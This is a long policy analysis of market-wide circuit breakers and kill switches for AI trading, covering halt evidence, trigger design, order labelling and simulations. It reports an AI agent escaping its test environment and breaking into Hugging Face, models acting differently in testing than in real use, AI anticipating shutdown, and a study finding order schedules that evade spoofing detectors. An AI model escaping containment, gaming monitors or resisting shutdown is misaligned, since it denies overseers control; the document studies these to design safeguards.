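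*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* applied the same method to March 2020. Volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened. Trading volume rose too, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The study concluded that, on balance, the halts helped.

Timing explains some of the disagreement over volatility. Guillaumie and colleagues also found no significant improvement in the first two minutes, but they did find one over five to ten minutes. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from whether a study had a comparison group, and I would give more weight to the two that did. All three found that trading becomes more expensive just after a pause, presumably because market makers are still unsure of the price.

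European pauses may work differently in a crisis. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, Guillaumie and colleagues counted 1,250 pauses, 658 of them within ten minutes of another pause in the same share. After these clusters of pauses, volatility was lower and the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed by 0.6% on average. Several short pauses may be better than one when traders need time to absorb big news. However, prices were so disturbed that day that they might have settled without the pauses.

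The study also found that when a share's main exchange paused, most traders on smaller venues chose to wait for the new price, an effect it calls a hidden circuit breaker. The gap between buying and selling prices on those venues grew from 0.4% to 1.1%. When a smaller venue paused instead, orders to the main exchange rose by 28%.

This is fairly reassuring for Britain, where a pause on the London Stock Exchange doesn't bind its rivals. But the Flash Crash is a warning against relying on it, because automatic systems sent orders to the remaining venues regardless of how few buyers were there. An earlier study of London's pauses, by Brugler and Linton, found that trading in a share got worse after it hit its lower limit, but that the pause helped stop the trouble spreading to other shares.

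### Whether traders rush towards a threshold

The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed as well. Chen and colleagues report that data support their model. In their literature review, Guillaumie and colleagues cite studies from Taiwan, South Korea and India that found prices or trading sped up near a limit. In Taiwan the effect was clear only for rising prices, and in India only for falling ones.

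Brogaard and Roshak's 2016 study provides the best evidence against the idea that circuit breakers cause a rush towards the threshold for a pause. American regulators introduced pauses for different groups of shares at different times, so they could compare shares that had a breaker with shares that didn't. They found no such rush. Well-informed traders held back some of their trades as the threshold approached, because a pause would stop them from using what they knew. Extreme price moves became rarer and less severe.

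A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. The study used shares close to the cut-off for S&P 500 membership, according to Global Trading. The Working Group also saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that on the other days it settled at various levels below the threshold.

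The Working Group's argument has two weaknesses. First, even if the index was heading for −9% anyway, a magnet effect could have brought it to −7% sooner. Second, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had hardly any time to rush or hold back. The index approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours.

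Differences in how long halts last may explain part of the disagreement. The Asian studies covered daily price limits, which can keep a seller from finding a buyer until the next day, and China's second threshold closed the market until the next morning. The pauses that Brogaard and Roshak studied lasted five minutes. A trader with a large loan has good reason to fear being unable to sell overnight, but much less reason to fear a five-minute wait. This explanation also fits Chen and colleagues' theory, although no study has varied the length of a halt while keeping everything else the same.

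The distance to the threshold probably matters as well. The S&P 500 fell by 7% or more in a day only 16 times between 1962 and March 2021, and a threshold that the market seldom approaches gives traders few chances to rush to trade before a halt. The type of trigger could also matter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, predicts a stronger magnet effect for halts that depend on price than for halts that depend on volatility.

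### What carries over to AI trading

The Flash Crash suggests that a brief pause could help if AI market makers all withdrew at once. A five-second pause was enough for buyers to come back, and most of them were probably programs. But AI market makers that treat a halt as a sign of danger might stay away longer, and nobody has data on this.

A pause helps less when a model is faulty. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market receiving mistaken orders and found that a circuit breaker prevented large price moves. It worked because the period of mistaken orders kept running during the halt, so fewer of them reached the market. A real model won't necessarily correct itself in 15 minutes. Unless its owner uses the halt to find the fault and switch the model off, the bad orders will resume when trading does.

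March 2020 is the closest precedent for many sound models selling on real news, and it suggests that a halt would only delay most of the fall. The delay could still help if the models have misread the news. In 2024 the ride-hailing company Lyft published a forecast with an extra zero, showing a rise of 500 basis points (5 percentage points) instead of 50. Trading algorithms bought quickly, and the share price rose 60% before people noticed the mistake, according to *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024). This happened in the evening session, when America's automatic price bands don't apply. A pause of a few minutes might have given someone time to check the figure.

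Trading agents that learn could also strengthen the magnet effect. Suppose an agent can sell now at a cost of 0.4%, or wait and risk selling for 3% less after a halt. Selling now is better if the chance of a halt is above 13%. People will estimate that chance differently, so their sales will be spread out, but a hundred agents that share a model may all reach the same estimate and sell at the same moment, which could cause the halt.

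Agents could also learn to buy when prices approach a threshold, which would slow the fall. An agent can profit this way if borrowers selling in a hurry have pushed prices too low. The language models that Hansen and Lee tested tended to trade against the trend, at least until the researchers encouraged them to seek profit.

No one has tested either possibility in a live market. Past prices contain few examples to learn from, because the US market-wide circuit breaker tripped on only five days between 1988 and March 2021, one of them under older rules. Pauses in single shares are far more common, so an agent trained on market data would probably learn to anticipate those first. An agent built on a language model might not need examples, because it can read the exchange's rulebook.

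## Designing a market-wide halt for AI trading

The Bank of England has not published a design for the halt that Breeden raised. Anyone designing one must decide what triggers it, which orders it stops, how severely it restricts trading, who controls it and how trading restarts. These choices depend on each other. For example, a halt on AI orders alone needs reliable labels on those orders, and a halt that needs an official's approval may start after the crash is over.

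### Switches for AI models in general

In politics, "AI kill switch" usually means the power to shut down an AI model wherever it runs. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. That week Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model the company has lost control of, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Companies would also have to report such incidents and keep forensic records.

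This power would be a poor fit for a market crash. If a hundred funds' models sell on the same headline, nobody has lost control of them. Shutting down a widely used model would also cut off customers who have nothing to do with trading, and it wouldn't cancel the orders that trading agents had already sent to an exchange.

British MPs have proposed something similar in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, as a last resort. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* reported that the government hadn't endorsed the amendment. It also pointed out that an AI service spread over several sites may restart at another one, and that the closed data centre may have been running other firms' trading and settlement systems.

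Andrew Bailey's remarks of 30 September 2026 were about the most advanced AI models and their ability to improve themselves. Popowicz described them as a call for an AI kill switch, but the passages quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) do not mention halting trading. In those passages, Bailey asked for rigorous testing before and after a model's release, to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thought formal regulation might follow but was the wrong place to start.

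### What should trigger the halt

The simplest trigger is a fall in price. Exchanges already use price triggers, traders understand them, and nobody has to prove that AI is involved. However, the trigger acts only after the price has fallen, and it can miss trouble that builds slowly.

The Bank of England and the FCA discuss such problems with an AI Consortium of people from banks, technology companies and universities. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members distinguished an outage at a shared supplier, which could spread trouble within minutes, from errors shared by many firms' models, which could spread gradually and might become visible only when someone compared the firms.

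A trigger could instead be based on unusual behaviour. An exchange could halt trading if offers to buy near the current price fell 80% below their usual amount. It could also measure how many traders are on the same side. If 100 funds each choose at random whether to buy or sell, the typical gap between the number of buyers and sellers is 10. If 80 sell and 20 buy, the gap is 60, which would almost never happen by chance.

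Either sign might appear before the price has moved far. But 80 funds would also sell if a company really had lost a large amount of money, so the trigger could halt trading when the funds were right as well as when they shared a mistake. Someone could also set it off deliberately by placing and cancelling large numbers of orders.

The best evidence of a malfunction is a report from the firm or supplier that found it. Such reports may come too late, as Knight Capital's 45-minute search for its own fault suggests. A firm may also hesitate to tell a regulator while it is still trying to sell its unwanted shares.

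It makes sense to set a different trigger for each response. Unusual behaviour alone might justify slowing trading, while a pause could also require a sharp price fall. A reported fault could justify blocking the systems that share it.

A designer must also decide whether to publish the trigger. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on controlling large groups of AI agents, proposes hiding the details of monitoring systems from the agents so that the agents can't game them. In *AI and financial stability*, a 2025 presentation, the London School of Economics economist Jón Danielsson warns that AI may anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect. But firms that don't know when a halt will come can't plan for one, and agents could learn roughly where the threshold is after a few halts. A reasonable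 compromise would be to publish the price threshold and keep the exact measures of behaviour confidential.

### Which orders to stop

A halt on all trading doesn't require a definition of AI or labels. It applies to everyone, so nobody gains by disguising an AI system. But it also stops everyone who wanted to trade for unrelated reasons.

A halt on AI orders alone would let people and older programs keep trading, and they might buy shares that had become too cheap. Such a halt would work badly if AI systems had been doing most of the buying.

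The narrowest option is to stop only the systems that rely on one faulty model. This would leave other AI market makers in place, but someone would have to know which firms use the model. Danielsson proposes that authorities collect information on which models firms use, where those models run, what they do, and when they have had major updates. Frazier also suggests disclosing which institutions rely on which models.

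Keeping such a register accurate would be hard. Suppliers often change their models at short notice, as members of the AI Consortium complained in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. A register updated every three months can show who uses a supplier but not who has installed a faulty version released yesterday.

The members also noted that firms can suffer correlated failures even when they use different underlying models, because the systems around the models share weaknesses. If a news feed sends out a wrong number, for example, blocking one supplier's model will not stop the other models that read the feed.

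### What order labels reveal about the model

The EU, India and China all require firms to identify algorithmic trading in some way, but none requires them to tell an exchange which AI model they used for an order.

EU rules, which Britain inherited, require trading venues to make their members mark orders generated by algorithms and identify the algorithm. The firm chooses the identifier, which must be unique to a particular set of code or trading strategy. Many venues let members attach a short number to the order and explain later what it stands for. This delay is acceptable for an investigation but not for a halt that must act within seconds.

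The identifier doesn't show whether an algorithm follows fixed rules or has learned its strategy. Two firms that rent the same model will use unrelated identifiers. The biggest gap is that the model may not appear in the venue's record. Suppose a fund's agent decides to sell 10,000 shares and sends the order to a broker, whose fixed-rule program splits it up. The record identifies the client and the broker's program, but not the agent that made the decision.

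India's securities regulator issued rules in February 2025 for algorithms that private investors use. The exchange gives each registered algorithm a unique identifier, which its orders must carry. The rules also separate algorithms whose logic users can see from "black box" ones, whose providers must register as research analysts and keep a report on each algorithm. The black box category comes closer to marking learned models, but it also includes simple rules that their owners keep secret. Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they send more than ten orders a second, so an investor's own language-model agent that sends one order a minute would not need to be registered.

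China relies mainly on registering accounts. Since October 2024, anyone who trades shares by program has had to report their accounts, funding, type of strategy and software before starting. Stricter rules apply to accounts that place and cancel at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. In a crisis, regulators could use these reports to find the accounts that trade by program, but they would struggle to find every account that relied on a particular version of a language model.

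To support a targeted halt, a label would have to identify the model that made the decision, its version and its supplier, and the broker would have to pass the label on with each order. Tomašev and colleagues propose part of this. Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would have an unforgeable identity tied to its legal owner. This would show whom to hold responsible, but not which agents run the same model, since those agents could have different owners.

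Firms would also have a reason to mislabel orders, because a firm whose orders escape the halt can sell before others do. A firm could have an employee click "approve" on every trade its agent suggests and call it human trading. An AI label would therefore have to apply even when a person approves the trade, as the EU's definition of algorithmic trading does. Regulators could later check labels against firms' records and fine firms that cheated, but the halt itself would have to rely on the labels firms had submitted.

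### From a speed limit to a full stop

Tomašev and colleagues also describe a tiered circuit breaker. It would monitor for volatility, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The mildest responses would raise transaction costs or limit the activity of particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential agent activity. A halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the problem, and full activity would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

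Tiers are a good idea because a mild response does little harm if the alarm is false. But the paper's proposal is for an artificial economy that is largely separate from real financial systems and where every agent must register. On an exchange, people and older programs trade in the same order book as AI agents. The exchange would also have to decide what counts as non-essential, and market making may look like an ordinary business on most days but is essential in a crash.

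Higher transaction costs on a stock exchange could backfire by driving away buyers before sellers, unless market makers were exempt. Suppose the exchange adds a fee of 0.1%, or a penny on a £10 share. A fund that expects the price to fall another 3% will still pay the fee and sell, but a market maker that earns half a penny a share will stop trading.

Limits on speed look more promising, but they have to count shares rather than orders, because an agent limited to one order a second can make each order a hundred times larger. Albert Kyle, an economist who studied the 1987 crash, has suggested a permanent speed limit. As Frazier describes it, traders would state how many shares they want and the maximum speed at which they will buy them, and the exchange would spread the trade over time. This would slow a burst of selling without anyone having to detect it, but it would also slow honest traders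 on every normal day.

Another mild response is to widen limits. EU rules already let market makers who have agreed to quote prices do so on easier terms when a market is under stress. A market maker that normally has to keep its buying and selling prices within 0.2% of each other might keep trading if it could widen the gap to 1%. Exchanges can also widen the price range in which a share may trade, so that trading isn't paused repeatedly. Neither measure stops a faulty program, though, and a wider price range lets it do more damage.

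A pause of a few minutes gives people time to check the news and lets buyers return. A full stop, which lasts until someone decides to end it, suits a fault that would outlast a short pause. But a long stop also gives traders more reason to rush to close their positions before it begins.

### When AI systems are also the buyers

The main objection to an AI-only halt is that it could remove the buyers a falling market needs. Danielsson similarly warns that financial systems may come to depend on AI, so switching it off could cause more disruption than leaving it on. In February, members of the AI Consortium gave the related example of a kill switch that also blocked payments across the financial system.

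Whether the objection holds depends on the AI systems' share of each side of the market. An AI-only halt helps only if it removes a larger share of the selling than of the buying. Suppose AI systems do 80% of the selling and 60% of the buying. Stopping them leaves 20% of the selling and 40% of the buying, so selling pressure relative to buying falls by half. If they do 50% of the selling and 75% of the buying, stopping them leaves 50% of the selling and 25% of the buying, so that pressure doubles.

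An exchange could exempt AI market makers from the halt as long as they kept offering to buy. This would protect the market from losing its remaining buyers, but it wouldn't bring back any that had already left. Firms would also have an incentive to label other programs as market makers, so the exchange would have to check that each one was offering both to buy and to sell.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models why AI could make a run on a market more likely. Each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ.

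An investor on the borderline between running and staying treats every share of others running, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. The chance of no crisis is then θ, so staying earns bθ − c on average, while running earns nothing. Investors therefore run if θ is below c/b.

Speed changes this threshold. Suppose people who try to run succeed with probability p, AI systems always succeed, and a share μ of investors are AI systems. The threshold becomes:

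θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If c is half of b and people succeed 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.30 in a market without AI and 0.40 in one where half the investors are AI systems. A market that could survive 35% of its investors leaving would therefore be safe without the AI systems but suffer a run with them, even though its assets are the same. People run sooner because they know that faster investors may leave before them.

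The same formula supports slowing AI systems down. If a speed limit lowered their success rate to the same 60%, the threshold would return to 0.30. However, the model has only one round of decisions and no halts, so it can't show whether agents would run earlier to avoid the speed limit.

Danielsson and Uthemann also think AI systems will read the state of the market more accurately. This doesn't change the threshold in their model, but it makes the outcome more extreme: almost everyone stays when conditions are above the threshold, and almost everyone runs when they are below it. Shared data and similar models make it easier for AI systems to coordinate on a run without communicating. They accept that AI can calm a market after a mild shock, when buying is profitable, but they expect a severe shock to play out in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

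Beyond halts, they want financial authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them directly to private firms' AI systems, monitor which systems the firms use, and set up support that starts automatically in a crisis. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* adds that authorities should outsource critical AI functions.

Automatic central bank support addresses the lack of buyers most directly. Central banks usually decide case by case whether to step in, and keep their plans vague. Danielsson argues that this is too slow for AI and prefers preset rules. Suppose a bond trades at £100 and the central bank has promised to buy or lend against it at £90. Agents then have less reason to settle on a strategy that pays off only if the price falls to £80.

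Britain's gilt crisis of 2022 shows how long a case-by-case decision can take. Gilt prices began to plunge on 23 September, and the Bank of England announced on 28 September that it would buy gilts. That was fast for a central bank, but a response that takes five days would come too late to stop a crash that lasts an hour.

Preset support might lead traders to borrow more because they know the central bank will limit their losses, or to push the price down to £90 so they can sell to the bank. Danielsson accepts that a badly designed scheme would encourage this. The public could also end up owning assets whose prices fell for good reason. The case for preset support is stronger for gilts than for the shares of a company that might be insolvent.

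Direct links between AI systems would let an authority ask private agents how they would respond to a shock. The answers may be unreliable because some AI models behave differently in testing than in real use, as Breeden noted in her speech.

Others doubt that AI changes as much as Danielsson and Uthemann suggest. In February, some members of the AI Consortium questioned whether AI poses market risks that older trading algorithms didn't, although others replied that it is less predictable and operates at a larger scale. According to Frazier, the economist Tyler Cowen expects the number of models to grow and trading strategies to become more varied. This could happen, since a fund with an unusual model may earn more than one that copies its rivals. But having many trading products won't help much if most of them rely on the same few language models.

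### Trapped hedges, margin calls and trading elsewhere

A halt can hurt firms trying to reduce their risk. Suppose a market maker has sold put options, which give their owners the right to sell it shares at a fixed price. To protect itself, it sells more shares as the price falls. If an AI-only halt stops its program from selling 200,000 shares and the price drops another 50 pence, the firm loses about £100,000 more than if it had sold them. If it expects this, it will charge more for options or sell its shares earlier.

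An exemption for orders that reduce risk would be hard to apply. The exchange can't see a firm's positions on other markets, so it can't tell whether a sale is a hedge. Funds selling shares they already own are also reducing their risk, so the exemption could let through the selling that the halt was meant to stop.

Halts can also leave firms short of cash. Suppose a fund owns £100 million of shares and has sold £100 million of index futures as protection. If share trading stops and the futures rise 3%, the fund must pay £3 million in margin, the cash that covers losses on futures. Its shares are probably worth about £3 million more, but it can't sell any to raise the money. Halting trading in shares and futures together avoids most of this problem, and central bank lending against the shares could cover the rest.

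A halt may also push trading elsewhere. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when European exchanges paused a share, most traders on smaller venues waited for the new price. An AI agent instructed to sell might not wait. If London blocked its orders, it could sell a British bank's American-listed shares in New York instead. Market makers who bought them would protect themselves by selling the bank's shares in London, through programs that didn't carry an AI label.

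American exchanges' new 23-hour schedule covers the whole London trading day, so during a British halt, firms could nearly always keep trading in America any shares that are also listed there. Britain could require the firms it regulates to halt their orders everywhere, but it couldn't bind foreign firms trading abroad. For large companies with shares in several countries, a British halt would work much better if American regulators agreed to copy it.

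### Who could order it

Only an automatic rule can act within seconds. Members of the AI Consortium warned in February that AI agents may shorten decision times so much that they strain existing kill switches, circuit breakers and procedures for escalating problems to senior staff.

An exchange's staff can see the order book and act within minutes, but they see only their own market. They also have a reason to hesitate, since a halt costs the exchange fees and may send customers to a rival. A regulator can coordinate several exchanges but needs longer to gather the facts.

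American authorities already have broad emergency powers, while British ones are narrower:

| Authority | Existing power | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Suspend all share trading for up to 90 days | The president must not object |
| SEC | Impose emergency trading rules for up to ten business days, or 30 calendar days with an extension | There must be an emergency, such as a major market disturbance |
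| Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator | Direct futures exchanges to act in an emergency | Doesn't cover shares |
| FCA | Make venues suspend an asset, or restrict a firm that it regulates | Works asset by asset or firm by firm |
| Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | Recommend action to the FCA, which must comply or explain why not | Can't order a trading halt itself |

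The SEC's power to impose emergency rules is probably broad enough for an order aimed at AI trading. But officials would have to define AI trading while the market was falling, and exchanges would then have to work out which orders to block. Writing the rule beforehand would be far better.

In Britain, the FCA could try to use its rulebook to require every venue to adopt the same automatic halt. The Bank of England could advise on the design and lend to firms during a halt, but it doesn't supervise share exchanges. If ministers wanted the Bank to be able to stop share trading, Parliament would probably have to change the law.

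These powers can work in sequence. An automatic rule could stop trading for five minutes, giving exchange staff time to look for the cause. The regulator could then extend the halt for the systems that share a fault, provided it published its reasons. If nobody acted, trading would resume. This default matters because an official who has to approve a restart may fear blame for the next fall and wait too long.

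### How trading starts again

The market can reopen after a fixed time, but a model that caused the trouble should stay off until someone has found the fault.

The AI Consortium's June minutes describe a procedure that its members designed for AI failures in general and that could help here. Firms would identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up in practice, decide on the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls prepared in advance. For a trading halt, that evidence might be the model's version, the news it processed and the orders that followed.

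The firm that runs a model would normally clear it to resume trading. But if 60 firms rent the same model, they would all need the supplier's help at once, and each would be under pressure to resume before its rivals. A regulator could require the supplier to confirm the cause before any of them resumed. Regulators are unlikely to be able to test a complex model themselves during a trading day.

The cause will sometimes lie outside the model, such as a wrong figure from a news agency, and the models may be safe to use again as soon as they have the correction. If an update caused the fault, firms could return to the previous version, as long as they had tested that it still worked. A model that misread accurate news should probably stay off for the day.

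The market may meanwhile have to reopen without its usual buyers. Suppose these orders are waiting in the reopening auction for a share that traded at £10 before the trouble began:

| Price | Shares on offer | Buyers without AI | Buyers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 60,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| £9.80 | 50,000 | 12,000 | 55,000 |
| £9.50 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 80,000 |
| £9.00 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 110,000 |

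With AI buyers, the auction price is £9.80 and 50,000 shares change hands. Their absence lowers the price to £9.00 and the volume to 30,000 shares, so the share would reopen 8% lower only because those buyers were missing. Other programs might then treat the low price as bad news and sell.

Price limits on the auction would reduce this danger. If the exchange refused to reopen below £9.50, it could extend the auction for a few minutes and publish the shortage of buyers, which might attract some. It could also let AI market makers back before other AI systems, provided they didn't use the faulty model. Another option is to pay some market makers to keep a simple fixed-rule program ready for such auctions. This would cost money every year, even if the program were never needed, but it would preserve the kind of fallback that Brunnermeier recommended.

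### A shared model misreads the news

Suppose that at 10:00 a news agency reports that a bank has lost £30 million on bad loans. Sixty funds use agents built on the same language model, which misreads the figure as £30 billion. The bank's shares trade at £10, and the true loss is too small to move the price.

The funds are trying to sell 6 million shares between them, at 10,000 a second. With AI market makers present, every 20,000 shares sold lowers the price by a penny. A trigger set at a 5% fall goes off after 100 seconds, when the funds have sold 1 million shares and the price is £9.50. When someone finds the error, the funds stop selling and the price can recover.

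The responses work as follows:

- Full stop: all trading pauses for five minutes. It then resumes at the last price, and another 5% fall triggers another pause.
- AI-only stop: this blocks 90% of the selling. The rest continues because it passes through brokers' programs without an AI label. The stop also removes AI market makers, who supplied 60% of the buying, so every 8,000 shares sold now lowers the price by a penny.
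- Slowdown: everyone may sell at only a tenth of the previous speed. Market makers become more cautious, and every 10,000 shares sold lowers the price by a penny.

How low the price goes depends on when someone finds the error:

| Response | Lowest price if someone finds the error at 10:05 | Lowest price if someone finds it at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | £8.50 | £7.00 |
| Full stop | £9.50 | £8.50 |
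| AI-only stop | £9.25 | £8.88 |
| Slowdown | £9.30 | £8.40 |

The full stop works best if people find the error quickly, because trading is still paused when they do. If they take 20 minutes, the selling resumes after each pause and the price keeps falling. The AI-only stop then does better, because it keeps most of the faulty agents out for the whole period. The slowdown does slightly better than the AI-only stop at 10:05 but worse by 10:20, because the slow selling adds up.

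The AI-only stop depends heavily on accurate order labels. If half of the selling lacked an AI label instead of a tenth, the price would fall to £8.25 by 10:05, which is worse than doing nothing. A stop aimed only at the faulty model would do much better. If it blocked 90% of the selling and left all the market makers in place, the price would fall only to £9.40 by 10:05 and £9.25 by 10:20. But someone would have to identify the model within 100 seconds, which today's order labels don't allow.

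At 10:01:40 nobody knows whether the report is wrong. If the bank really had lost £30 billion, an AI-only stop would trap the clients of AI funds in a collapsing share while everyone else sold. A pause for everyone would delay the fall without shifting the loss onto one group. Until labels improve, a short pause for the whole market is the safer first response. A longer block on the faulty model could then follow once someone has identified it.

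## Testing a halt before it is needed

A market-wide halt might go years without tripping, so a fault in it could stay hidden until a crash. A designer can find some faults earlier by replaying past crashes, simulating a market full of trading agents, having each firm trip its own kill switch, and rehearsing the halt with firms and venues together. A halt that passes all four tests may still stop trading far too often, because real crashes are rare.

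### Replaying past crashes

In a replay, a computer runs recorded prices and orders through the proposed trigger to find when it would have gone off. This takes few resources and can settle some arguments about thresholds. For example, a 6% threshold would have stopped American trading on 11 March 2020, as well as on the four days that month when the 7% threshold did.

A replay of recorded trading can't show what would have happened after a halt, because the later orders were sent while the market was still open. If the trigger goes off at 2:40 and the recorded price is 3% lower by 2:45, nobody can tell whether a halt would have prevented that fall or only delayed it. Traders who knew about the threshold might also have sold before it was reached.

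History also contains few crashes to test against. A trigger that catches only 55% of crashes would still have a 5% chance of catching all five crashes in a replay. To support a catch rate of 95% to the same standard, a trigger would have to catch 59 crashes out of 59.

Small, fast crashes are more common. Pham and Ngo (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, collected 66 of them in bitcoin futures. But these contracts trade around the clock with little liquidity, so a halt trigger that works for them may not work for shares.

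### Simulating a market full of agents

A simulation lets traders react to the halt. The experimenter has trading programs place orders in an artificial order book, triggers the same crash with and without the halt, and compares how far the price falls.

The result of a simulated test depends heavily on how the experimenter expects traders to behave. Pham and Ngo also built a simulated bitcoin market with four types of trader. The crash rate was 17.6% when a language model estimated the traders' behaviour from measurements of the real market, and 0.8% when Pham and Ngo instead treated all values in a range as equally likely. A halt would therefore have 22 times as many crashes to prevent in the first version as in the second. They consider the first version more realistic, and it may well be, but neither figure measures how often bitcoin really crashes.

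The result of a test also depends on what it assumes happens during the pause. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) simulates one hour of trading in a single asset. In one scenario, a program like the one in the 2010 Flash Crash sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, pushing the price down 9.2% before it recovers. One safeguard copies the American price bands, including the five-minute pause, and the sell program stops during that pause. A real fund manager might use the pause to cancel the program, or might still have all the remaining shares to sell when trading resumes. The pause would look much better in the first case, so a careful test should include both.

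Simulations can also help explain why a remedy works. *CrashGym* (2026) lets the experimenter switch on the causes of a crash one at a time, including market makers' withdrawal and forced sales by borrowers. Suppose each 1% fall in price leads to forced sales that lower it by another 0.3% and withdrawals that lower it by another 0.2%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 2%. Without the withdrawals, it would grow to only 1.43%. The two remedies in *CrashGym* are to cut borrowers' positions before the shock and to place a standing offer to buy. Neither is a halt, but a similar set-up could show whether a halt helps mainly by bringing market makers back or by sparing borrowers from forced sales.

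Simulated traders may be too sensible to test a halt properly. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models priced an asset close to its fundamental value, formed only small bubbles and varied their strategies less than people do. Saxena and colleagues later produced large bubbles with some models, but a market made up only of language models could still lack the human panic that a halt must handle.

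Agents may also behave differently in a test than in real trading. Brunnermeier argues that nobody can verify an AI agent's objectives from outside. If he is right, no simulation can prove that the agents are safe. A simulation can still test whether the halt works when agents misbehave, so the experimenter should include some that are designed to misbehave.

### Project Logos

The most relevant simulation for Britain is Project Logos, which the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents built on language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will also study how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints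 over time, and which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less alike.

The comparison with fixed rules may be the most useful part. If both groups sell together after bad news, there is little reason to design a halt for AI alone. Suppose the correlation between any two managers' decisions is 0.3 for language models and 0.1 for fixed rules. In the earlier example of 100 funds trading £10 million each, the typical imbalance would be £554 million for the language models and £330 million for the fixed rules. From the difference, regulators could roughly estimate how much selling pressure the language models add.

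According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers will observe the agents, compare them with rule-based ones, identify what drives correlated behaviour, examine whether it amplifies stress, and then explore interventions. The partners plan to produce a proof of concept and a report.

The halt appears to be a recent addition to the list of possible interventions. Breeden's letter to MPs of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), predates the launch. It describes simulation work with international partners and gives one example of a remedy, building public policy objectives into the agents' goals. Breeden added the halt at Sintra in June. The work was still under way on 27 November, according to Business Quarter, and no results had appeared.

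Logos may not settle how a halt should work. Dividing money between assets is a slower decision than cancelling an order, so the project seems more useful for showing whether agents sell together than for testing a five-minute pause.

### Why zero alerts don't prove that an agent is safe

A firm can run a smaller simulation to test the controls around its own agent. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated sessions with two Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each 12-minute session, the model saw the order book once a minute and chose its orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (standard trading units) at low cost or to act as a market maker.

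The study distinguishes gates, which are pre-trade controls that block orders, from detectors, which inspect orders afterwards and raise an alert if they find a suspicious pattern. Three of the four detectors look for patterns that resemble spoofing, in which a trader displays orders to move the price, trades on the other side and then cancels the displayed orders. The fourth looks for self-matches, where an account trades with itself.

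Every alert in the language-model sessions was for a self-match by a model acting as a market maker. Without a gate or a reminder about proper conduct, Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions. With the gates on, there were no alerts.

The gates reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, the lots it both bought and sold, by about 15%. They rejected 89 of its orders, but only 16 of those would have been self-matches. Another 63 broke a limit on how many different prices the agent could quote. A firm that looked only at the alerts would miss the drop in fills, and might not realise that loosening that limit could reverse much of it.

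The absence of alerts shows that the gates worked, not that Sonnet behaved any better. Sonnet kept submitting orders that would have traded with its own other orders, and the gates rejected them before there was a trade to detect.

Size limits can hide a problem in the same way. One gate caps an account's waiting orders on each side at twice the usual quantity at the best price, while one detector looks for at least three times the usual quantity. That detector can't go off while the gate is on.

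Detectors can also miss harmful patterns. Nandi and colleagues had a computer search for schedules of orders that would move the price without raising an alert. In one version of the market, an obvious schedule raised an alert every time, but the search found another that kept 81% of the benefit and raised none. This schedule cancelled one large order before placing another further from the best price. When it traded, the only order waiting was too far from that price for the detectors to count.

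Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to find such schedules. It refused in all 240 rounds, but someone could still use an ordinary search program instead.

Some of the schedules were less successful on real prices. When the researchers replayed them without gates on recorded Nasdaq prices, which moved more than the simulated ones, the schedules triggered alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. A firm should therefore test its controls on both simulated and recorded prices, and record what its agent tried to do as well as what the controls allowed.

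*TradeGauntlet* tests one account at a time, with no other strategic traders in the market, so it can't show what happens when many agents fail together.

### Tripping the switch on purpose

To learn whether its kill switch will work on a real exchange, a firm has to trip it with the production model running and the usual staff on duty, because a simulation can't show this. The AllPath breaker showed that weeks without a trip are very little evidence that a breaker works.

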